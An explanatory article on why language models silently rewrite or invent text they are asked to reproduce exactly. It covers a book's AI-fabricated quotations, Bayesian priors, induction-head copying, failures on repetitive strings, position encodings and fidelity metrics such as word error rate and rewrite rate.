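# Training AI models to reproduce text exactly instead of paraphrasing it

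## What exact reproduction means and which tasks need it

Exact reproduction means returning a text unchanged, whether it is the words a speaker said, the letters on a page or the digits in a table. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this much of the time, but they also tend to correct spelling, drop hesitations or tidy the wording of quotations. These changes are easy to miss because the altered version often reads better than the source. Researchers have mostly studied the problem separately in speech recognition, document reading, quotation, programming and translation, and they don't always use the same name for it.

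One public case shows several versions of the problem. On May 12, 2026, the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is real. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, and two days after that the paper ran a front-page story about quotations in the book that AI had made up. Rosenbaum's own account, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), published in October, put the number of faulty quotations at 26. The notes to a November interview on The Jordan Harbinger Show, *Steven Rosenbaum* (2026), put it at about 20 and say that some 30 people who worked on the book had missed them.

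Rosenbaum says he wrote the book himself and used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language. The early errors were easy to spot because they were dead links, false document identifiers and quotations without any source. But during 15 months of editing, the AI also "fixed" some quotations, as he puts it, and some of the errors that read smoothly survived five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

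The Times checked only some sections of the book and found more than half a dozen bad quotations. Its story, reprinted by the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several, which were wrong in different ways. The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she "never said" a passage comparing AI to a mirror. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two sentences credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* are not in it and are also wrong. A quotation from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was authentic, but it came from a 2023 radio interview, not the book that Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre had used the first phrase of a quotation attributed to him. The second phrase fitted his views, but as far as he knew he had never said it. "One might say that about my work, without the quotation marks," he told the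 Times.

Misquotation can happen even when the model has the source. In an interview in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* (Lasica, 2026), published the day the book came out, Rosenbaum complained that when he gives ChatGPT a transcript and asks for five good quotes, it too often returns quotes that aren't in the transcript.

The Times had a similar case. In an editors' note that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted on May 10, the paper said that a remark attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, was an AI-generated summary of his views that the AI tool had presented as a quotation. Tobitt (2026) includes the case in *AI journalism mistakes*, a running list of many newsroom mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette. Most of the others involve fake authors or undisclosed AI writing and have little to do with copying.

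### Literal fidelity, truth and invention

Literal fidelity is how exactly an output reproduces the wording or characters of its source, including any errors. If a witness said "I seen him", a transcript with high literal fidelity keeps "seen", and if an invoice misspells a customer's name, a copy with high literal fidelity keeps the misspelling.

Literal fidelity is different from factual accuracy, and a text can have either one without the other. The second half of the McIntyre quotation was a fair paraphrase of his position but a false quotation. A perfect copy of a false sentence has literal fidelity even though the sentence is false.

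This is harder to see because people call both kinds of error "hallucination". According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term originally covered output with no grounding in the input, then spread to fluent but false statements about the world as models became more capable. Many researchers now separate "factuality" from "faithfulness". *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) gives placing the Eiffel Tower in London as an example of a factuality error and adding unsupported claims to a summary as an example of a faithfulness error.

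Literal fidelity is stricter than faithfulness to meaning. A summary can be faithful to its source without sharing a full sentence with it. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) study the copying of long passages from a document. They point out that earlier work on faithful generation aimed to preserve meaning, whereas in their setting one wrong character or formatting error counts as failure.

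Some evidence suggests that models meet the looser requirement quite well even when the source is false. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured facts into prose, using both true facts and versions altered to be false. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, outputs based on the false versions scored only 0.049 points lower on average. Another language model assigned these scores by judging meaning, so they can't show whether the models would have preserved exact wording. Still, the result counts against the simple idea that models "correct" whatever they have learned is untrue.

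Invention is the production of text without a source. The Swisher passage looks like invention, since nobody has pointed to a real remark behind it. *Rewriting* here means starting from a real source and silently replacing what it says with something more plausible. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*: a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text as input, transcribes "prbolem" as "problem". Some papers call this overcorrection.

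Lee and colleagues also distinguish rewriting from guessing at text that is hard to see. Other researchers had earlier blurred or covered parts of a document to test whether a model would omit the illegible characters or fill them in. Lee and colleagues instead changed characters and kept them fully legible. If a model returns "problem" from such a page, it has produced the likelier word even though the altered spelling was clear. Both failures produce plausible text that isn't in the source, but a sharper scan fixes only guessing.

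Rewriting and invention can be hard to tell apart in practice, as with McIntyre's half-real quotation, but the distinction is useful because they need different checks. Checking a suspected invention means finding out whether a source exists at all, while checking for rewriting means comparing the quotation with a known source. The advice in the notes to Rosenbaum's podcast interview is to open every link the AI supplies and confirm that the exact quoted words appear on the page, which covers both checks.

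*Normalization* means bringing text to a standard form in spelling, case, punctuation or spacing. A model may do this unasked, for instance by modernizing an old spelling, which is a form of rewriting. Researchers also do it when they score a model, so that trivial differences don't count as errors. Lee and colleagues, for example, remove special characters and collapse runs of spaces in both texts before comparing them. That suits a study of misread words but can't show whether a model preserved the spacing, so an error rate means little without the scoring rules behind it.

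### Five kinds of task

**Speech.** A verbatim transcript keeps every "um", repetition and false start, while an intended transcript keeps only what the speaker meant to say. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) gives the example of "I i [uh] li-like intended transcripts", which becomes "I like intended transcripts". Clinicians use patterns of hesitation and repetition as markers of neurological and speech disorders, so an intended transcript can omit diagnostic evidence. Speech recognizers also cut off people who stutter and make more errors on their speech.

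**Page images.** Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software reads a page character by character. Lee and colleagues note that it has no language model that could override the printed text, and that many organizations are now replacing it with vision-language models, which can override it. The researchers are concerned about legal papers, medical records and historical manuscripts. A patient could be harmed if a model changed a rare drug name to a common one, and a historian could lose the spelling that dates a manuscript.

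**Quotation.** A false quotation harms the person quoted, as when Barrett was credited with a claim that she rejects. It also harms the author who trusted it. Rosenbaum had events canceled and a recorded podcast dropped.

**Data copying and editing.** Programmers ask models to copy keys, constants and lists from one place to another. Zhang and colleagues observe that one wrong character in an API key (the password-like string that lets one program use another) can stop the code from running. Somebody will probably notice that, but worse errors go unnoticed. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks for a module containing a long list of sensor calibration values. If the model drops a few, the code can still run and pass superficial tests. An error can also go unnoticed in an allowlist, the list of users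 or addresses that a system admits, where one missing entry shuts out someone who should have access. Editing one paragraph of a document also requires the model to copy all the others exactly. Mistakes there harm whoever signs the document, and in a contract a small change to a clause can alter what the parties owe each other.

**Translation.** A translation can't be identical to its source, so exactness here has a weaker meaning, which is keeping the original's repetitions, vagueness and mistakes even where a freer translation would improve on them. Readers usually can't check this because they don't know the source language. An asylum applicant, for example, could be harmed if a vague answer were translated as a definite one that then seemed to conflict with a later statement.

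### When correction is what the user wants

Most people who dictate a message do not want their hesitations in it. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that intended transcripts are easier to read and for other software to process, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can correct genuine errors in a document. A model that always copied slips would be a worse assistant for a lot of ordinary work.

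Correcting the source is a fault only when it goes against the instruction or isn't disclosed. A human editor who fixes a typo in a quotation and puts the fix in brackets also changes the source, but the reader can see where. Requests are also often ambiguous. "Transcribe this" could mean a verbatim transcript or a cleaned-up one, and Wagner and colleagues argue that most training of speech recognizers leaves that choice implicit too. Some output that looks like disobedience probably reflects a default that nobody specified.

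A clear instruction may sometimes be enough to get exact reproduction, but *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) reports a discouraging result from a related task. The study gave models published grading schemes with defects, such as cases that fit no category or fit two, and allowed "none" or "several" as answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, both with step-by-step reasoning switched off, mostly picked a single category anyway, which hid the defect. Telling them to read the text literally made no significant difference. However, a reported comparison covers only 13 defects, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models were applying a text rather than copying it.

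### How models produce text, and how training changes them

A language model processes text in *tokens*, chunks that may be a common word, part of a rare one or a few digits. Haque and colleagues note that a long number can be split into several tokens. To copy that number, the model must get each of those tokens right in sequence.

Models first learn by *next-token prediction*. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This gives the model a *language prior*, a learned expectation of which text is likely before it processes a particular source. For example, "problem" is far more likely than "prbolem" in almost any sentence. When a model copies ordinary prose, the prior mostly agrees with the source and does no harm,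 but it can cause copying errors where the two disagree.

*Decoding* turns those probabilities into text without changing the model's weights. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, while sampling draws one at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. Either way, the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early error can cause later ones. In constrained decoding, a program limits which tokens the model may produce at each step, for example to continuations found in the source.

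The remaining methods do alter them. *Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on examples of the desired output. For copying, an example might pair a recording with a transcript that keeps every "um". The model usually still learns by predicting the next token, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. This isn't always enough. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on copying strings made of only two symbols, and copying failures persisted.

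*Preference optimization* trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, making the output marked as better more likely relative to the other. People or a program can mark the pairs. Training pushes the model toward exactness if the marked transcript is the one that keeps the hesitations, but toward rewriting if people mark whichever version reads more smoothly.

In *reinforcement learning with a programmed reward* (researchers usually say "verifiable rewards"), the model produces its own attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Exact copying suits this method unusually well because a program can compare two strings with little compute and without judging style. For recordings and scanned pages, someone first has to supply a correct transcript, unless the researchers made the page from a known text, as Lee and colleagues did for their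 tests. The model learns only from what the program checks. If the program converts everything to lower case before comparing, the model gets the same reward whether or not it preserves capital letters.

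## Why language models change text they are asked to copy

When copying text, a language model may replace an unlikely word with a likely one, such as "prbolem" with "problem". It may also lose track of its position in repetitive text and return, for example, 290 letters from a row of 300 identical ones. These errors have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Training on polished text probably also makes models more likely to rewrite what they are asked to copy, although researchers have tested this much less directly.

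### When the likelier word wins

Bayes' rule gives a simple account of rewriting. Under this rule, the odds that one reading is right rather than another depend on how strongly the evidence on the page favors it and on how common it is in general, which is what the language prior supplies. Multiplying the two gives the final odds:

final odds = odds from the evidence × odds from the prior

Suppose a page contains "prbolem", and the image favors that spelling over "problem" by 200 to 1, but the prior favors "problem" by 10,000 to 1. The combined odds are then 10,000/200, or 50 to 1, in favor of "problem". Greedy decoding would return "problem" every time, and sampling would return the printed spelling about 2% of the time.

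The evidence would have to favor the misspelling by more than 10,000 to 1 before the model copied it. Requiring this much evidence lowers errors on clean text. Imagine 10,001 places where one of the two spellings appears, with "problem" in 10,000 of them and "prbolem" in one. At odds of 200 to 1, the image favors the wrong spelling about once in 201 cases. A reader that trusted the image alone would misread "problem" about 50 times. A reader that also used the prior would make one error, on the real misspelling.

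Next-token training penalizes a model more when it gives the correct token less probability, so the total penalty for adding 50 typos is far larger than the penalty for failing to copy one. If someone has already corrected the training transcripts, the model isn't penalized for failing to copy that typo either. Testing on clean text also doesn't measure this error, and a model that rewrites more can score better on such a test.

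The prior suits typical text, but people who need an exact copy often have an untypical source, such as a child's essay or a 17th-century letter. A different prior would change the result even if the image were no clearer. If the model gave "problem" prior odds of only 100 to 1 over "prbolem" when the user asks for an exact transcription, the same evidence would make "prbolem" more likely, by 2 to 1.

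The prior, P(output), could matter even when the input is typed text. Unlike a scan or a recording, typed text reaches the model as exact tokens, so in principle there is no uncertainty about the input. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) explained why the prior could still have an effect in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) The output with the highest P(output | input) is also the one with the highest P(input | output) × P(output). In a task with a single right answer, P(input | output) should be zero for every wrong answer, which would make P(output) irrelevant. But neural networks rarely produce exact zeros, so several candidates can remain possible, and P(output) then favors the more common one.

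To test this, McCoy and colleagues gave five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, tasks that a few lines of code could solve. These included decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, reversing a list of words, and "article swapping", which means exchanging each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The likely outputs were sentences from a news site. To create unlikely outputs, the researchers substituted improbable words and then shuffled everything except the first and last word. The last row of this table comes from a follow-up on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

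| Model and task | Accuracy, likely output | Accuracy, unlikely output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, reversing words | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-4, article swapping | 83% | 2% |
| o1-preview, decoding rot-13 | 92% | 47% |

Some of the errors look just like rewriting. When the researchers changed one word of a likely sentence to a less likely word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. In one case, the decoded text should have said that names were "chanted" for security reasons, but GPT-4 returned "changed". On a rarer cipher, GPT-4 produced an unrelated passage from *Hamlet*. That is closer to invention, but it has the same explanation, because with almost no usable evidence, the output comes almost entirely from the prior.

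These results describe older models. The follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found that o1-preview did much better than the earlier models on many of the tasks, especially article swapping. It still did worse when the right answer was unlikely, and it used more hidden reasoning tokens on those cases. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further. Each task also requires the model to transform the text, which creates room for doubt that plain copying might not. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the preprint of the original study, cautions that language models may not actually compute a likelihood and a prior, so Bayes' rule predicts the pattern of errors here but may not describe what happens inside the network.

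Recent evidence also suggests that improbability alone doesn't make models rewrite text. Random letters are about as improbable as text gets, yet Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that frontier models copy them almost flawlessly. A plausible explanation is that a model's prior changes the text only when it favors a specific alternative. "Prbolem" is one swap away from a very common word, whereas a random string has no similar string that is much likelier. This explanation is an inference from comparing the studies, and neither tested it.

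For images, *LinguDistill* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers strengthened the language ability of a small vision-language model by training it to imitate a teacher model, then compared it with a version that had a weaker language prior. On 50 items of meaningless text, the model with the stronger prior failed on 11 and the other on 4. The model with the stronger prior read "PEAEC" as "peace", for example. This difference is in the direction the Bayesian account predicts, but a gap of seven items could partly be chance, and the researchers inferred the role of the prior from the look of the errors.

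The prior covers word order as well as spelling. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tests these separately on page images of Ancient Greek editions, scrambling characters inside words in one test and moving whole words in another. A model could in principle keep every odd spelling and still put the words back in their usual order. The section on page images describes evidence about where in the network such changes arise, from layer-by-layer probing of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model.

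### How a model finds the next token to copy

When language models copy text, they seem to find their place mostly by matching the last few tokens of the copy against the source, whereas a person copying a long number by hand might keep a finger on the digit they have reached.

The best-studied mechanism for this is the *induction head*. An attention head is a component that, at each step, assigns weights to earlier tokens and passes on information from the ones with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two such heads in different layers. Suppose a model is copying "Pay Mr Ruiz 4,471 pounds", has produced "Pay Mr Ruiz" so far, and treats each word or number as one token:

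1. A head in an earlier layer has added to each token a record of the token before it. The "4,471" in the source therefore carries the record "preceded by Ruiz".
2. The induction head compares the latest token of the copy, "Ruiz", with those records.
3. The record at "4,471" matches, so the head puts most of its weight there and raises the probability of "4,471" as the next token.
4. The model outputs "4,471". That becomes the latest token, and the same comparison now leads to "pounds".

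No step in the circuit depends on what the tokens mean, so it can repeat random tokens as well as sentences. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by how they behave on repeated random tokens. But the circuit also doesn't count how many times a token has appeared. If the source mentions Ruiz twice, followed by different amounts, a match on "Ruiz" alone can't determine which amount comes next, and the model needs more context to tell the two places apart.

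Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that small models made only of attention layers copy this way, but mostly correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test at a somewhat larger scale. Disabling all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of repeating synthetic sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but got much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Frontier models are far larger than any of these.

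Language models can copy ordinary prose by meaning as well as by matching tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate group of attention heads that copy whole words by meaning. Token induction heads attend to the next token, while these "concept induction heads" attend to the end of the next multi-token word, where models tend to store the word's meaning. They disabled each group in turn by replacing its output with an average value. Disabling the concept heads in Llama-2-7b made it worse at translating and producing synonyms but left literal copying intact. With the token heads disabled, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy lists of English words.

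Disabling 32 token heads made Llama-2-7b paraphrase text it should have copied. Given a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, it dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and reordered other phrases. The same intervention made Llama-3-8b rewrite a Python loop as a shorter expression meant to do the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a patient reads CANARY aloud as "parrot".

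This suggests how intact models might come to rewrite text. Copying a misspelling or an awkward phrase would depend on the token heads, while the meaning heads would push the output toward the usual form. But the experiment tested only the effect of removing the token heads, so it doesn't show that an intact model misquotes because the meaning heads outweigh them. The results were also less clear for one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b.

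### Losing the place in repetitive text

If models copy by matching nearby tokens, repetitive text should be harder to copy, because the same few tokens occur in many places. A July 2026 study, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested this on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus.

One of its tasks was to copy strings made of two symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long. Some strings were 95% one symbol. The researchers built others by repeatedly adding a random symbol and then a copy of the whole string so far. In the second task, the models received a list of 200 to 500 readings from a simulated physics experiment, such as a pendulum or a triangle wave, and had to convert it to a Python list. The readings repeated exactly every 2 to 10 values. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol or number matched, though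 the scoring ignored how the lists were formatted.

All the models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. This measure is harsh because one error fails the whole string. A model that got each symbol right 99.98% of the time, independently, would still fail more than half of the 4,000-symbol strings. The models also ran with limited reasoning, which was switched off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set to low for Gemini. But the inputs fit easily within the models' context windows.

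The study also varied how repetitive the sequences were while keeping each at 1,000 symbols. The researchers repeated a short block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipped some symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more of the blocks were left unchanged.

Guo and colleagues found the same contrast with ordinary letters in October 2026. They asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. The strings were made of random letters, long runs of the same letter, or one letter throughout. The models had almost no trouble with random strings, but on repetitive ones they sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 112 of its 500 trials on repetitive strings, and in none of its trials on random ones.

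The difference arises because a few symbols identify a place in a string less precisely when the alphabet is smaller. Three letters can form 17,576 sequences, so three letters are usually enough to identify a place in a random string of 1,000 letters. With a two-symbol alphabet, three symbols can form only eight sequences, and each occurs about 125 times on average in a random string of the same length. In a string of identical letters, every place looks the same, so the model has to keep track of how many letters it has copied to stop at the right point.

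A preference for plausible text does not cause this failure. A run of 290 identical letters is no more natural than a run of 300, and the models copied the random strings well even though those are implausible. The test with flipped symbols is weaker evidence, because a model that had picked up the pattern might "correct" a rare flip, which would be a small case of rewriting. The single-letter strings and the exactly periodic lists avoid this problem because they contain no odd symbol to correct.

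One obstacle to copying by counting is how models represent position. Most current models use *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. When a model copies a string of 50 tokens, each source token is a little over 50 places back, and for a string of 500 it is a little over 500 places back. The right distance changes with the string's length, but RoPE is better suited to fixed distances. The July study proves that a one-layer model with this kind of encoding can't copy every string of up to five symbols, even when the strings use only two different symbols. It also proves that two layers are enough in principle, so training must be steering larger models away from counting.

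The researchers looked inside a small RoPE model that they had trained to copy and found that it used a mixture of methods. Some attention went to the markers around the source, which could help to establish position, and some followed the matching pattern of induction heads. On a string that the model copied wrongly, the last layer also put weight on wrong tokens at regular intervals near the right one. GPT-5.5 might fail in the same way. This is a conjecture, but it fits both the length effect and the repetition effect.

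The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B kept failing even though it had trained on two-symbol strings from the same imbalanced family that the study used for testing, in a setup with 200,000 examples. This suggests that collecting more copying data may not solve this particular problem.

Changing the position encoding helped much more. The study's alternative, *2D-RoPE*, gives each token a row number and a column number, as if the text were on a grid, and starts a new row at every line break. If the copy is on the line below the source, each token to be copied is in the previous row at a fixed column offset, however long the string is. The researchers pretrained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with each encoding and fine-tuned them on imbalanced two-symbol strings, with at most about 1,000 tokens to copy. At the largest size, both versions were nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens. At 2,000, the RoPE model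 got 26.8% of strings right and the 2D-RoPE model 100%. At 8,000 the scores were 0% and 61.8%. Average scores on common-sense questions were about the same. (The study's results for the recursively built strings are identical for models of two different sizes, which looks like a copying error of its own, so I'd ignore them.)

2D-RoPE doesn't help someone using an existing chatbot, because a model has to be pretrained with the new encoding. Without line breaks, it works much like ordinary RoPE, although the researchers also built a version that learns where rows should begin. They tested it on symbols and numbers. It may help a model find the right place in a letter with misspellings, but the study gives no evidence on whether the model would then keep them.

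Guo and colleagues reached a similar remedy in a different way. Their small models with standard encodings also failed on repetition. Near the longest training length of 2,000 letters, a RoPE model copied 97% of random strings correctly but only 26% of single-letter strings, with large differences between training runs. They then built a two-layer model in which four attention heads track position in cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens, counted from a marker at the start of the text. The four cycles together give each position a different pattern for 5,005 tokens (5 × 7 × 11 × 13), after which the patterns repeat. This model copied all the test strings perfectly up to 2,000 letters and nearly all up to 5,000, but its accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35% at 5,008. The drop is good evidence that the model was copying by position, since matching nearby letters would have worked just as well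 at 5,008 as at 5,000.

### Polished training text and human ratings

Training data may teach models to favor polished text. Published text has usually been edited, and speech data often mixes verbatim and cleaned-up transcripts without labels (see the section on speech). Some training tasks also teach correction explicitly. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) includes a task in which the model is given a passage with some characters replaced (for example, 3% to 8%) and must produce the clean version, changing "Indiaiduals" to "individuals". This is a reasonable way to teach spelling, but it also rewards corrections that a faithful transcript must not make.

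A model can also learn to paraphrase from another model. The *LinguDistill* researchers examined questions that their model got wrong but the version with a weaker prior got right. In some cases, their model had looked at the correct part of the image but reworded the text. They suggest that this came from the teacher model, which had been trained on text that paraphrases its source.

*Post-training* then turns a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on model answers and often some optimization against human ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then adds rambling text about Jeb Bush and John McCain. A post-trained model gives one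 tidy sentence. Most users and raters would prefer the second answer, but the same preference is a problem if raters apply it to transcripts, because tidying a transcript makes it less exact.

Comparisons of base and post-trained models show a shift in style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had both kinds of model continue the same human-written openings and found that less of the post-trained models' wording matched a large collection of human text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human range of styles, while some of the instruction-tuned version's texts varied little in style.

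However, post-training doesn't always shift style in the same direction. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. After tuning, em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words to zero, and formatting marks fell from 28 to 5. An OpenAI model in the same study used 14 em dashes per 1,000 words. Ten topics is a small sample, but the results give reason to doubt that post-training has a single effect on style, let alone on copying.

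All of this concerns what models write when they are free to choose the words. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) comes closest to comparing how base and instruction-tuned models copy. It examines how they process repeated items and reports that tuning shifts the default from "automatic" to "controlled" processing. That could matter for copying, since induction heads are a fairly automatic mechanism, but it is far from showing that tuned models misquote more.

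I think there is little evidence that post-training makes models more likely to change text they are asked to copy. That's plausible, but post-training could also make copying more accurate, because a tuned model can at least follow an instruction to keep every error. A direct test would give a base model and its tuned version the same passages, with some words deliberately misspelled, and count how many misspellings each one preserves. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, but Feucht and colleagues avoided that problem by showing the text twice and letting the model continue with another copy.

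## Measuring whether the text was reproduced

Before choosing a metric, testers have to decide which differences between a source and its copy count as errors. A changed capital letter can make a password useless, but it matters much less in a transcript of speech, because speech has no capital letters.

How strictly a match is defined can change a score a lot. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of whether language models follow professional codes of ethics, uses another language model as a judge, which has to quote any passage it decides breaks a rule. Of 1,343 quotations, 62% matched the answer character for character. Another 288 were in the answer but lacked its formatting symbols, and accepting them raises the share to 84%. Accepting 133 more that the judge had shortened or reordered raises it to 94%. Ignoring formatting symbols seems harmless for most purposes, but a quotation with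 reordered words is a misquotation.

### Which differences count

The table lists six levels of matching, roughly from the strictest to the loosest.

| What has to match | Example of an allowed difference | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Every character | None | Code, keys, account numbers, text outside a requested edit |
| Every character, after unifying Unicode and spacing | Two spaces in place of one | Transcripts of printed or handwritten pages |
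| Letters and digits, ignoring case and punctuation | "Yes, Minister" and "yes minister" | Finding a quotation in its source |
| Everything except marked omissions | "We saw … nothing" for "We saw, that night, nothing" | Quotations in journalism, scholarship and law |
| The words, in any standard written form | "Mr" and "Mister" | Verbatim transcripts of speech |
| The meaning | Any accurate rewording | Translations and summaries |

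Comparing every character suits code and other text that a computer will use. In an example from *Render Before Reading* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini transcribed the variable name "eclf2" from an image as "ec1f2", replacing the letter l with the digit 1.

This comparison is too strict for most page transcription. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, can represent "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look identical, and a standard conversion called NFC turns both into the single character. Another conversion, NFKC, also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so a scorer that used it would miss the serious error of copying "10²" as "102".

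In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) chose sensible rules for typewritten archive pages from Uruguay. They removed markup that the models had added, merged repeated spaces and unified line endings, but kept case, accents, punctuation, hyphenation and line breaks. Even merging spaces would be wrong for some code, since Python uses indentation to group lines.

Quotations are a special case because writers may omit words if they mark the gap. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of whether models can detect faulty legal citations, has rules under which an ellipsis excuses only the words left out at that point. If a lawyer writes "[W]here" to show a changed capital, the checker leaves that word out of the search. If any other visible part of the quotation doesn't appear verbatim in the court's opinion, the whole quotation fails. A program can apply similar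 rules by splitting a quotation at each ellipsis and searching for the pieces in order. But the omitted words can include a "not", so a quotation can pass this check and still reverse what the source says.

A verbatim transcript of speech has to match every word, including each "um", but the spelling of a number or title usually doesn't have to match, since "22" and "twenty-two" sound the same. Only the last of the six levels can apply to a translation.

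The levels don't form a perfect sequence, since a scorer can allow an ellipsis and still require matching capital letters. One document may also need more than one level. *Render Before Reading* measures ordinary word accuracy and checks byte for byte every token that contains a digit, an "@" or "://", which covers most amounts, email addresses and links.

Reporting the levels separately also helps. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could support medical answers with verbatim quotations from clinical guidelines. The paper labeled each acceptable quotation as exact, normalized (with small differences in case or symbols) or elided (with an ellipsis). A single pass rate would not have shown how many of the accepted quotations were inexact.

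### The formulas, and one page scored with each

Most of the common metrics use *edit distance*, the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one text into another. If S, D and I are the numbers of each and N is the length of the reference, then:

- Word error rate (WER) = (S + D + I) / N, counted in words
- Character error rate (CER) = (S + D + I) / N, counted in characters
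- Edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text), usually counted in characters
- Exact match = outputs identical to their references / all outputs

Two other metrics need a source with words that are known to be misspelled or otherwise altered:

- Perturbed-word recall = altered words that the model returns as altered / all altered words
- Rewrite rate = altered words that the model returns in their original form / all altered words

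Suppose a page has 600 words and 3,500 characters, and 40 of the words are misspelled. A model copies everything exactly except 12 of the misspelled words, which it silently corrects. Each correction takes two character edits, as when "prbolem" becomes "problem".

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 12 / 600 | 2% |
| CER | 24 / 3,500 | 0.7% |
| Edit similarity | 1 − 24 / 3,500 | 99.3% |
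| Exact match | 0 / 1 | 0% |
| Perturbed-word recall | 28 / 40 | 70% |
| Rewrite rate | 12 / 40 | 30% |

A WER of 2% would look very good in most reports, even though the model changed almost a third of the words that someone might have wanted to preserve. Another model that copied all 40 misspellings but misread 12 ordinary words, with two wrong characters in each, would have the same WER, CER and edit similarity as the first, but its perturbed-word recall would be 100%.

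The contrast is larger on a more typical page with only four misspellings. A model that corrects all four gets a WER of 0.7% and an edit similarity of 99.8%, but a recall of zero. Exact match detects the problem but doesn't measure its size.

Recall and rewrite rate add up to 100% in this example only because the model made no other errors on the altered words. If it had returned "probelm" for "prbolem", that word would have lowered recall without raising the rewrite rate. The OCR benchmarks GlitchText and CHAOS-Bench use versions of these two measures.

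The rewrite rate also depends on whether it is calculated as a share of all altered words or only of the errors on those words. On the worked page, the model rewrote 30% of the altered words, but rewriting made up 100% of its errors on them. Lee and colleagues' table gives shares of errors, with categories that add up to 100%, although their text sometimes describes the figures as shares of all altered words. A reader who compared those figures with another study's rewrite rate for all altered words could easily and mistakenly conclude that one model was many times worse.

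A single page is too small a sample for this measurement. With 28 successes in 40 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 55% to 82%, even if each word is independent. One analysis in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pages with 3,564 altered words, which gives a much narrower interval.

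Perturbed-word recall also doesn't measure the rest of the page. A model could preserve every altered word but omit a paragraph between them, so testers should report WER as well. In Wang and colleagues' formula, an altered word counts if it appears anywhere in the output, as many times as it appears in the source. This works well when each altered word is unusual, but it could count a word the model failed to preserve if the altered form also occurs elsewhere on the page.

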